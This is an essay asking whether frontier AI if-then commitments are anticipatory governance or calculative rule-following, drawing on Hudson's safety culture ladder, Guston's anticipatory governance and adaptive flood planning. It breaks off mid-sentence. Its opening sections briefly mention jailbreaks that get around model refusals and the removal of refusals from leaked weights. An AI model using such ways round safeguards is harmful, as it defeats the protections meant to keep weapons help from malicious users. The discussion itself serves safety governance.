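# If-then commitments in frontier AI: anticipatory governance or calculative rule-following?

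## What if-then commitments are and why their character is disputed

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and work on the model or its release will wait until they are. Since 2023, most of the leading AI companies have published such promises as part of their plans for severe risks. They make them for models that do not exist yet. The question here is whether that makes the commitments an exercise in foresight or a careful way of following rules.

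The companies in question are frontier AI developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Such a model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

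The abilities of frontier AI models emerge in training and are not designed one by one, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. A capability evaluation is a test meant to show whether a model has, or is close to having, a dangerous ability. An evaluator might ask the model questions about virology, or give two groups of volunteers the same task, one with the model's help and one with only a search engine, and compare the results.

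### The parts of the promise

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea in 2023. He has since urged companies to adopt it. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that if a model has capability X, it requires safeguards Y, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both until Y is ready. He credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper.

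Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer both know how and want to. An expert willing to coach beginners, answering their questions and looking at photographs of their work, would increase that number, and a capable enough model could give the same coaching to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that no model was close to being able to do this.

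The trigger, which he calls a "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He explains in footnotes that the person has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance could mean anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the losses from Covid-19 as a point of reference.

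The developer must then adopt two safeguards. It may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and it may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Either safeguard alone would be inadequate. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even a model that couldn't be jailbroken would be dangerous once its weights leaked, because whoever held them could train the refusals away.

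Under the delay clause, a developer that cannot manage this must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. That probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear, which makes this the demanding part of the promise. Karnofsky allows for an "escape clause", in which a developer reserves the right to carry on if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building something more capable. METR has suggested wording that would require a developer using the exception to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

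If-then commitments depend on knowing whether a model has the capability in question. The decisive experiment would have novices try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help, which is out of the question, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, or have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat channel to learn where novices most need help. In 2024 they mostly ran simpler tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to be able to help build a real weapon, but a good result is much weaker evidence that it can. A developer can therefore leave a buffer between the test result that prompts action and the level of capability that would be dangerous. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic's early policy was to test at every fourfold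 increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could not cross the buffer between two tests.

If-then commitments suit risks whose safeguards cost a lot or take years to prepare. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky points out that if quick and cheap measures would deal with a danger, a developer can take them as soon as the danger looks plausible. He also wants a trigger to have very high stakes, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. He suggests that fraud might not qualify, since banks could respond to early incidents before the losses grew too large.

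### From company policies to law

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy's "AI Safety Levels" are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which describes processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". By mid-2024 Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework, and "frontier safety framework" is now the general name for such documents.

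Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and the United Arab Emirates' G42, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what they would do if they reached them. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced is looser than Karnofsky's definition. Companies may base a threshold on capabilities, but also on estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

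The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that December. The newer frameworks came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Some signatories missed the deadline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had published nothing, including Zhipu and the French company Mistral. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, still recorded no framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

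Not every framework contains an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's full sense. METR found limits on use in all twelve frameworks and protection of the weights in eleven, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A comparison of these lists shows that six developers had all of these elements at the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

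Lawmakers have since begun to require these documents, while leaving much of their content to the companies. California's SB 53, whose main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe in it how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a little more specific about form, calling for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit these rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the stricter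 American state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. The promises companies chose to make in 2023 therefore matter for regulation as well.

### The present form

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks: conditional protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but developers differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test, how much buffer they leave and how far the promised response goes.

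The three oldest frameworks show how much commitments can vary within the if-then formula. These are the versions Bengio and colleagues compare, with the biological trigger as METR quotes it.

| Developer and version | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons | The "ASL-3" standards for deployment, security or both |
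| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release and security controls during development; at the higher "Critical" level, a halt to development until stronger safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A "Critical Capability Level": help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Security and deployment measures, with early-warning tests that have their own alert thresholds |

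The triggers are similar, but a model that meets one would not necessarily meet the others. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the fact that novices already get some help from 2025 chatbots does not make the next model look harmless. Google DeepMind's trigger depends on expected harm, which has to be estimated because no test of a model measures it directly. The link between trigger and response has also varied. OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels from the start, whereas the first version of Google DeepMind's framework let the company choose safeguards case by case. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers typically set no numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

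One row of the table is already out of date. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, a rewrite that loosened its promise to pause. The latest entry lists version 3.4.

### Two readings

On one reading, if-then commitments resemble anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to steer a technology while steering is still possible. A developer makes the commitment before the dangerous model exists, so it knows what to prepare for. If it expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years, it can work out what security and staff it will need by then. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that explicit thresholds can give developers a reason to demonstrate safety proactively.

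The opposing reading comes from the safety culture ladder. The psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues use it to rank organisations in five stages, from pathological to generative. At the middle stage, which they call calculative, an organisation manages safety through systems, procedures and collected data, and deals with the risks it has listed and measured. A document full of triggers, tests and required safeguards closely resembles this approach. A proactive organisation, one stage higher, looks for the next problem before it causes harm, including problems nobody has listed.

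The calculative reading applies a theory of industrial safety to AI. Critics of the frameworks have made the arguments behind it, mostly without using that theory's terms. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks cover only a subset of risks and give less attention to others, such as unlawful surveillance. Karnofsky, a defender, concedes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. But not all criticism supports the calculative reading. The Future of Life Institute says that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. A company that added all of these would be better at the calculative stage, but it might be no more proactive than before.

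No serious source seems to place AI developers on the ladder. A search of preprints for the names of the five stages found none, but this is weak evidence because the search was narrow and could have missed journal articles, books and consultants' reports. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks partly on whether the company has "a strong risk culture". One framework earned 75 percent on this criterion for its explicit mention of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. This score reflects how a company describes itself, whereas Hudson's stages concern how an organisation behaves. The Future of Life Institute comes closer to assessing behaviour, with an indicator for reporting culture and the treatment of whistleblowers, but it grades companies from A to F and does not sort them by stage.

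## The calculative stage of safety culture and how it differs from the proactive stage

Researchers began to use the term "safety culture" regularly after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and they still disagree about its definition. Roughly, an organisation's culture is the set of values, beliefs and habits that its members share, and a safety culture is one that gives special importance to safety. The safety culture ladder is one of several scales for grading such cultures. It developed in the oil and gas industry, so most of its examples involve rigs, refineries and injured workers.

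### From three types to five stages

In 1993 the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types according to how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hide information and managers punish whoever brings bad news. A bureaucratic organisation tolerates people who bring bad news but may ignore what they say, and each department looks after its own responsibilities. A generative organisation actively looks for information and trains people to report it. Westrum did not call these types levels of maturity, but *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) treats them as an early maturity model, a scale on which an organisation can move from worse practice to better.

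Hudson, then at Leiden University, turned the types into a ladder through work with the oil industry, particularly Shell. He and his colleagues added a reactive stage above the pathological one and a proactive stage below the generative one, and they renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative". In *Risk and profitability*, a 2017 talk for the government agency Safe Work Australia, Hudson says that companies hated to sound bureaucratic. His 1999 workshop paper *Safety Culture* gives a more informative reason for the name, that safety is calculated at this stage. The organisation uses quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis to justify safety measures and judge whether they work.

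Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson published a fuller framework in 2006, based on earlier literature and interviews in the petroleum industry. For each aspect of safety, it briefly describes what a company is like at each of the five stages. Hudson counts 18 aspects for personal safety (injuries to individual workers) and about ten more for process safety (rare, large events such as explosions). They include how a company communicates, conducts audits and rewards good performance, and what status its safety department has. Employees read the descriptions and choose the one that sounds like their workplace. Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006), in *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*, also studied how employees saw the framework.

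Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, a paper from 2001, sums up each stage in a motto. In paraphrase, they are:

- **Pathological:** nobody cares about safety as long as the organisation isn't caught.
- **Reactive:** safety is important, and the organisation does a lot about it after every accident.
- **Calculative:** the organisation has systems in place to manage all its hazards.
- **Proactive:** the organisation works on the problems that it still finds.
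- **Generative:** safety is how people do business there.

### Where the calculative stage ends

Calculative and proactive organisations have the same kind of systems, but a calculative organisation believes that its systems cover its hazards, while a proactive one assumes that they have missed something, as the word "still" in its motto implies.

An organisation is at the calculative stage when it manages safety through systems that it actually uses. It sets priorities and assigns resources to them, trains its staff, assesses its risks and collects data on the results, with most of the direction coming from the top. At the proactive stage, it has made those systems effective and uses them to find and fix problems before they cause harm. Managers still lead at this stage, and they do not hand much of their power to the people who do the dangerous work until the generative stage.

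In the Safe Work Australia talk, Hudson says the calculative organisation is "still inherently reactive" despite all the data it collects, because it waits for something to happen, while the proactive organisation asks what is coming next. In 1999 he had likewise called the calculative stage a reactive approach that uses past experience to determine future behaviour. Figures on injuries and equipment failures arrive after the event, so a company that relies on them will be slow to notice the risk of a kind of accident it has never had.

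This distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, because Hudson also puts risk assessment at the calculative stage, even though it deals with accidents that have not happened yet. Acting before harm occurs is therefore not enough to make an organisation proactive. The organisation also has to doubt its assessment and keep looking for what the assessment left out. Hudson doesn't put it in these words, but otherwise it is hard to see why he places risk assessment where he does.

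Hudson's account of Shell supports this reading. Shell's process for managing hazards had four steps. Staff identified the hazards of an operation, starting from a shared register and adding new ones as they found them. They then assessed which hazards were serious enough to need active management, decided how to control those, and planned how to recover if the controls failed. While Shell was developing the system, some people argued that adequate management made the recovery step unnecessary. Hudson thought this attitude was dangerous, and later saw it as a sign of a calculative culture at best. These people had listed hazards and controls in advance, like everyone else at Shell, but they trusted the list too much.

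The 1999 paper contains a table that describes every stage on several dimensions. These are some of its contrasts between the calculative and proactive stages, paraphrased.

| | Calculative | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Many graphs and statistics with no follow-up; reports of failure go up and little feedback comes down | Managers go out, look for problems and discuss them; feedback reaches the supervisors |
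| Procedures | Large numbers, preferably off the shelf, with few checks on whether people know or use them | The workforce rewrites them |
| Targets | Nobody challenges them | People complain about targets set from outside |
| Managers | They care about safety but do not always know what is going on | They care and they know |
| Timing | Action lags behind knowledge | Time and resources are available for improvements even before an accident |

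In the same table, Hudson describes the supervisors of a proactive company as obsessed with safety statistics. So a company that measures a lot isn't necessarily calculative, and measuring less doesn't make a company proactive.

### What an organisation gains by becoming calculative

"Calculative" sounds like a criticism, and Hudson's early papers reinforce that impression. In 1999 and 2001 he described the calculative organisation as blindly following all the logically necessary steps, and said that up to and including this stage, "safety culture" is best used to describe only formal and superficial structures. By 2017 he was more generous, counting every stage above the pathological as a culture of safety. He said that companies which organise their risk assessments and priorities are very successful and make a big difference to their performance. They are driven to go further when they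 reach the level they had wished for and find that it isn't good enough.

Hudson traces the oil industry's calculative systems to the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 men on a North Sea platform. Before the disaster, regulators mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, often in response to particular accidents, and auditors might check a site by counting its fire extinguishers. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, wanted companies to manage safety systematically and to prove that their system was working in a document called a safety case. The industry's rate of injuries that led to lost working time improved after 1989, when these systems began to take effect. Shell had begun to improve in 1986, after it introduced general safety principles.

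Hudson says that one can infer the effect of the management systems from these figures but can't prove it. At one company, a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people to restricted duties, so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time. This illustrates what can go wrong at the calculative stage, since the managers improved the number partly by changing what it counted. Hudson adds that attitudes to safety still shifted a great deal over the years.

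He also argues that no organisation can skip the calculative stage, because a proactive culture includes systems typical of a calculative one, and a reactive company has to build and run those systems first. He bases this on logic and doesn't claim to have tested it by tracking companies through the stages. If he is right, a management system is necessary but not sufficient for the proactive stage, and a company that abandoned its procedures to become proactive would be more likely to end up reactive.

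Hudson argues that organisations struggle to move past the calculative stage because it is comfortable and because managers, once results improve, decide that the problem is solved and cut back on the effort. Regulators help organisations reach this stage but can make it harder to leave, since the later stages often involve dropping specialised safety staff and extensive management systems that the law requires. He prefers rules that set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Safety researchers have long disagreed about how far firm rules should bind people who know the work, and the same question arises in the argument over Anthropic's 2026 policy.

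### Two cases from one disaster

In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Transocean owned the rig, and BP was responsible for the well. Hudson was an expert witness in the litigation and uses the disaster in two examples.

The first is about safety job cards. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Hudson noted that 110 staff on the rig were submitting an average of more than 100 cards a day, nearly one each, "not that it helped". This fits his definition of the calculative stage well. Staff used the process and it produced plenty of data, but the data did not reveal the danger that mattered. Hudson calls this going through the motions of safety management.

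The number of cards doesn't show how good they were or whether anyone acted on them. The example was also chosen in hindsight, and other rigs may have collected as many cards without blowing up and received no attention. But it does show that a disaster can happen despite a busy process. It also fits a wider pattern that Hudson describes, in which companies hoped that managing personal safety would lead to process safety. He cites the disasters at Longford, at BP's Texas City refinery and on Deepwater Horizon as evidence that it did not always.

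His other example concerns BP's Operating Management System, which the company developed in response to the Texas City disaster. Hudson considered it the best safety management system in the world at the time. In the Gulf of Mexico, BP introduced it on its own assets before those of other companies, such as Transocean's rig. According to Hudson, BP's risk committee met and decided not to apply the local version of the system to the well that rig was drilling. He was prepared to argue in court that the system would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon disaster. This is an expert witness's opinion, not a court's finding.

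The cards show the limits of the calculative stage, because people used the process and it didn't work, but the BP case shows the value of that stage if Hudson is right about it. BP only had to use the system it already had, without foreseeing anything unusual. A purely calculative organisation that applied its procedures everywhere, without imagination, would have been safer than BP was on that well. Using Deepwater Horizon as an argument against systems and procedures therefore leaves out half of what Hudson says about it.

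### Documents and organisations

When companies tell Hudson how advanced they are, he asks why they are so good, and they list everything they have "in place". He then asks whether they are using any of it yet, and they often say they have a plan and will start next week. If they are using it, he asks whether it is any good. Some admit that a few processes don't work well, but say they dare not stop using them because that would show a lack of commitment to safety.

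His questions correspond to steps on the ladder. A company moves from reactive to calculative when it starts to use the measures it has put in place, and from calculative to proactive when it makes those measures effective. A document can show what measures a company has put in place, or at least what it says it has, but not whether staff follow the procedures under pressure or whether the procedures work when followed.

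A document alone therefore cannot show where a company stands on the ladder. The same manual could sit on a shelf in a reactive company, govern daily work in a calculative one and serve as the starting point for further searching in a proactive one. Proactive organisations keep the systems of the calculative stage, so one would expect to find a manual full of procedures at either stage. BP is a warning, because an outsider who had read only the text of its management system would have rated the company very highly. The text of a frontier safety framework likewise cannot show which stage its developer has reached.

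Documents are still modest evidence. A company that has never written down its hazards is unlikely to be managing them systematically, and a manual that nobody has revised in ten years suggests that nobody is looking for new problems. But behaviour is the most important evidence. Hudson gives the example of an aircraft engineer working alone at three in the morning. Hudson may not be able to predict what the engineer will do from a questionnaire about values and attitudes, but he can infer the engineer's values and attitudes fairly accurately by watching the engineer work. For the same reason, he thinks regulators dealing with advanced organisations should audit their culture rather than their detailed activities.

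Even good evidence of how an organisation behaves rarely places it at a single stage. Hudson compares its position to a footprint, typically with most of the weight in the middle, at the calculative stage. The heel is at the reactive stage, because the company still reacts sharply to some events. The toes are at the proactive stage, where a few parts of the organisation are trying to get ahead. An organisation can be at different stages on the many dimensions of safety culture, and the whole footprint can move to lower stages as well as higher ones.

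Hudson's evidence suggests that BP was at more than one stage in 2010. It had an excellent system that it used in some places, which is calculative, but it had not begun to use that system on the well that blew out, so there it had not fully moved beyond the reactive stage. Calling a company "calculative" therefore means that it is mostly at that stage, and a single proactive team or reactive lapse doesn't refute the label. But if a company can be at several stages at once, almost any incident fits almost any rating, unless the rater says beforehand which dimensions matter and how much.

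### How far to trust the ladder

Hudson wrote in 1999 that his table of descriptions had reliably distinguished the stages in the oil and gas industry, but he gave no figures. In the 2017 talk, he said that many employees who used the descriptions to rate their company placed it between two stages. He came to suspect that they were raising the score slightly, mixing what was true with what they hoped for, because they wanted to feel that their workplace was not so bad.

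Hudson now asks people which descriptions their organisation could reasonably reach in 24 months, and says that almost everyone then chooses a single box without hesitation. The company can then work on the gap between that stage and its present one. This seems a sensible way to start a conversation about improvement, but it doesn't correct the original measurement, because knowing where people would like to be in two years doesn't verify where they are today. The bias isn't always upward either, since Hudson has seen groups of employees use safety surveys to send their managers a message about industrial relations.

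Independent reviewers have found little testing of safety culture maturity models. *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (Goncalves Filho and Waterson, 2018) reviewed 41 publications that developed or used these models between 2000 and January 2017, 28 of which built on Westrum's typology. Eighteen reported no check of either reliability, which is whether a tool gives consistent results, or validity, which is whether it measures what it claims to measure. Eleven assessed reliability in some form. Fourteen checked content and face validity, for instance by asking employees whether the descriptions matched safety in their organisation. That is a weak test, because a description can seem accurate without predicting anything. Only one of the 41 covered reliability and all four kinds of validity the reviewers looked for.

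The newer literature is not much better. Curti and colleagues found 17 studies from 2021 to early 2024, twelve of which presented a new model. Five of the twelve had been tested for reliability, and only two had been validated. None of the 17 studies used a model to find out whether a safety intervention had worked, which is probably the test managers would care about most. Steijn (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adds that the card-sorting tool based on Hudson's stages was not originally meant for assessment.

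There are also objections to the idea of a ladder. Goncalves Filho and Waterson point out that maturity models suggest steady progress towards an ideal state, while beliefs about safety can rise and fall over short periods. Hudson's footprint partly answers this, because he says explicitly that organisations can slide back down it. The reviewers' complaint about theory is harder to answer, because the models imply that something moves an organisation from one stage to the next, but few of their users say what. *Health and safety maturity in project business cultures* (2012), a study of seven project organisations, also questions whether organisations mature in a straight line towards a safety culture.

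It is unclear how closely a better safety culture is linked to fewer accidents. In their review *Safety Culture*, Bisbey and colleagues (2019) report that some interventions have succeeded but that the link between safety culture and safety outcomes is "largely inconsistent". Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a study by Stian Antonsen, who compared a qualitative and a quantitative description of the culture on one Norwegian oil and gas platform. The two differed so much that he doubted whether such assessments can predict anything.

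In defence of maturity models, Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that the discussion these models prompt may be worth more than the score. Employees who argue over which description fits their group may learn something that a questionnaire would not reveal, and companies can adapt the descriptions to their own work. On this view, the ladder is useful for developing an organisation but was never very good for measuring one. Hudson's own use of the 24-month question fits that view.

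The distinction between the calculative and the proactive stage can survive most of this criticism. It makes sense to ask whether an organisation only manages the hazards on its list or also searches for others, even if nobody can score the answer reliably. The claim that proactive organisations are safer than calculative ones is less secure. Hudson gives good reasons for it, but the research does not firmly establish it, so calling an organisation calculative describes how it works without proving that it is less safe than it could be. The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether companies can climb such a scale. He also thought that his field had not decided whether to push every company to the top or to be content if most of them became calculative.

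## Anticipatory governance, prediction and plans with triggers

Hudson's ladder grades organisations by how they deal with the hazards of work they already do. Anticipatory governance comes from the study of new technologies, where nobody can list all the hazards because much of the technology doesn't exist yet. The term is narrower than its everyday meaning, so a promise can be forward-looking without being anticipatory in this sense.

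The idea of anticipatory governance took shape around nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. A 2003 US law required research on the social effects of nanotechnology and regular public input into decisions about it. The National Science Foundation then funded a centre for this work at Arizona State University. Guston (2010) sets out the centre's aims in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. He defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, extended throughout society, to act on a variety of inputs and manage an emerging technology while that is still possible. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) repeats this definition almost word for word.

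On this definition, anticipatory governance belongs to a society. No single company could therefore have all of it, and no document, including a company's policy, could do more than contribute to it.

### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston divides the capacity into three activities. The first, foresight, means developing several plausible futures and presenting them for discussion. In one workshop, the centre's researchers developed scenarios with a laboratory that was designing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. The workshop led the laboratory's scientists to change their research focus.

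Engagement brings scientists and the public together, ideally so that each learns from the other. In spring 2008 the centre organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which lay people in six parts of the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston thinks they reached discerning judgements. He also concedes that concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants are reasonable, and he wonders who would run such a forum to influence policy directly.

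Integration means that social scientists and humanities scholars work closely with scientists and engineers, often in the laboratory. The centre coordinated twenty such studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the scientists typically became more reflective about their work and changed some of their laboratory practice.

Barben, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008) that nobody can build these three capacities separately, and Guston says that the centre's experience supports this. The public needs scenarios to deliberate on, and scientists can't take account of public values until someone has found out what those values are.

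All of this evidence comes from the centre itself, and most of it concerns what happened to the participants. It shows that the activities are feasible, but not that they made nanotechnology safer. Guston doesn't claim that they did. He says the centre's role was to demonstrate the capacity, and that putting it fully into operation was a job for others.

### How anticipation differs from prediction and precaution

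Guston insists that "anticipate" does not mean "predict". He traces the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and relates it to "capacity". In his sense, anticipating means preparing for several plausible futures without knowing which will happen, whereas a forecaster tries to say which future will happen or how likely it is.

Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, illustrates the difference with two chemists. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity research, was speaking and writing about atomic energy early in the twentieth century, although he had no idea how anyone would release it. By 1915 the prospect of nuclear war appalled him. Michael Polanyi recalled that when a radio listener asked about the technical uses of relativity in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any. (According to the transcript, Polanyi did answer,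 talking about relativity's effect on our conception of the world.) The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that science is too unpredictable for anyone to steer.

Guston replies that people can discuss where research might lead without predicting it. They only need a plausible picture, which can come from almost anywhere. The physicist Leo Szilard got his from H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war. When Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he already knew what it could mean and didn't want the idea to become public.

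This example benefits from hindsight. Soddy turned out to be right, but his case doesn't show how many equally plausible dangers never materialized. Guston accepts that Soddy's foresight does not prove that prediction is possible. Soddy also failed to convince the public or scientists like Polanyi, so he had no capacity to govern what he foresaw.

Anticipatory governance also differs from precaution, which roughly means restricting a technology because it might do serious harm, before anyone has proved that it does. Guston places anticipatory governance between "doing", where the technology goes ahead and people adapt to it, and "banning", which he associates with calls to halt nanotechnology research until researchers have met safety conditions. The options in between include licences, liability rules, standards, codes of conduct and testing regimes. *The ethics of anticipation*, from the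 Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, similarly warns against "mere precaution", because a one-sided focus on risk can hide opportunities. On Guston's scale, an if-then commitment combines a testing regime with a conditional ban.

Anticipation, like the proactive stage on Hudson's ladder, requires more than acting before harm occurs. Someone who installs sprinklers acts before a fire, but is dealing with one familiar danger in a standard way.

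Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, discusses three criticisms of anticipation by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Nordmann argues that talk about the future can make one imagined future look inevitable, distract people from what is happening now, and give them an illusion of control. Urueña replies that Nordmann understands anticipation too narrowly, as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come. He distinguishes four modes of anticipation (predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic) and defends the last, in which a wide range of people scrutinise whether imagined futures are plausible and desirable.

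Nordmann's criticisms seem to apply more to trigger lists than to open-ended scenarios. A company that has committed to watching for six dangerous capabilities may give less thought to a seventh, and may believe that it has covered the whole problem. But giving up on anticipation is risky too. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can influence a technology most easily in its early stages, when they know least about its consequences. If developers wait until they know which dangers are real, they may be too late to do much about them.

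### Which components an if-then commitment has by its form

How much of anticipatory governance does Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment already contain?

An if-then commitment involves some foresight, because somebody has to imagine a model that doesn't exist and describe what would make it dangerous. But it needs only one imagined danger per trigger, no matter how the developer came up with it. A company that held scenario workshops for a year and one that copied a competitor's list could write identical commitments.

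The case that if-then commitments achieve integration is weaker. A capability evaluation does bring a question about harm to society into the technical work, and the answer can stop that work. But Guston's idea of integration is broader. It involves people from other disciplines helping researchers reconsider what they are doing, whereas engineers could run every evaluation in a framework without talking to a social scientist.

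The if-then form does not require engagement. A developer can write the trigger, choose the safeguards and decide whether the model has met the condition without consulting anyone. Publishing the result informs the public, but Guston's idea of engagement is a two-way exchange.

An if-then commitment therefore contains a product of foresight and something similar to integration but narrower, and it involves no engagement. A developer can add what is missing without writing it into the commitment.

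### Signposts, triggers and pathways

The literature on anticipatory governance contains little about triggers. A separate literature on planning covers them, and it developed through work on problems such as flood defence, airports and water supply.

Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, criticises planners for choosing the future they consider most likely, often by extending a trend, and designing the best plan for it. Such a plan can go wrong quickly if the future differs even slightly from the forecast. He thinks planners should ask which actions available today are likely to serve best, given that they cannot predict the future.

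Walker is concerned with "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are or how to value them. Planners could prepare for the worst case, but that is expensive and may still fail if something unexpected happens. They could also focus on recovering quickly when things go wrong, or choose a fixed plan that works tolerably well in many possible futures. For the deepest uncertainty, Walker recommends a plan that changes as conditions change, a method he first outlined with Rahman and Cave in 2001.

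Such an adaptive plan relies on signposts and triggers. Planners monitor signposts to see whether the plan is meeting its goals or whether one of its known weaknesses is beginning to matter. A trigger is a critical level of a signpost, or an event, at which they take an action they have already prepared. They do not have to predict when that will happen.

A related method deals with longer sequences of decisions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) has the planner form a strategic vision, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that any policy may stop working as conditions change, and calls the point at which it does an adaptation tipping point. Planners draw the possible routes like a metro map, with time or changing conditions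 along one axis. Where one line ends, they have to change to another. Drawing the map early helps them see whether a cheap choice today would rule out a route they may need later. An if-then commitment resembles a single junction on such a map.

### A flood plan, step by step

Walker lists the Thames Estuary among the places with an adaptive plan. Thames Estuary 2100 is the long-term plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal flooding. To make the logic of such a plan easier to follow, the example below uses invented round numbers for an imaginary estuary city with a tidal barrier.

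Walker's design phase has five steps. The planners first set a goal, such as keeping the city's flood risk below a certain level, and note constraints such as money and shipping. They then choose a basic plan, which here is to maintain the existing barrier and walls, and write down the conditions it needs to succeed, such as a high enough barrier and sound walls.

In the third step, the planners ask how the plan could fail and do what they can about it immediately. They might reserve land for a second barrier, because the site would be hard to recover once it was covered in houses. In the fourth step, they set up monitoring by choosing mean sea level, the height of storm surges and the condition of the walls as signposts, and giving each a trigger. Finally, they prepare the responses. Walker mentions studies, engineering designs, and political and financial plans, which the planners keep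 until a trigger is reached.

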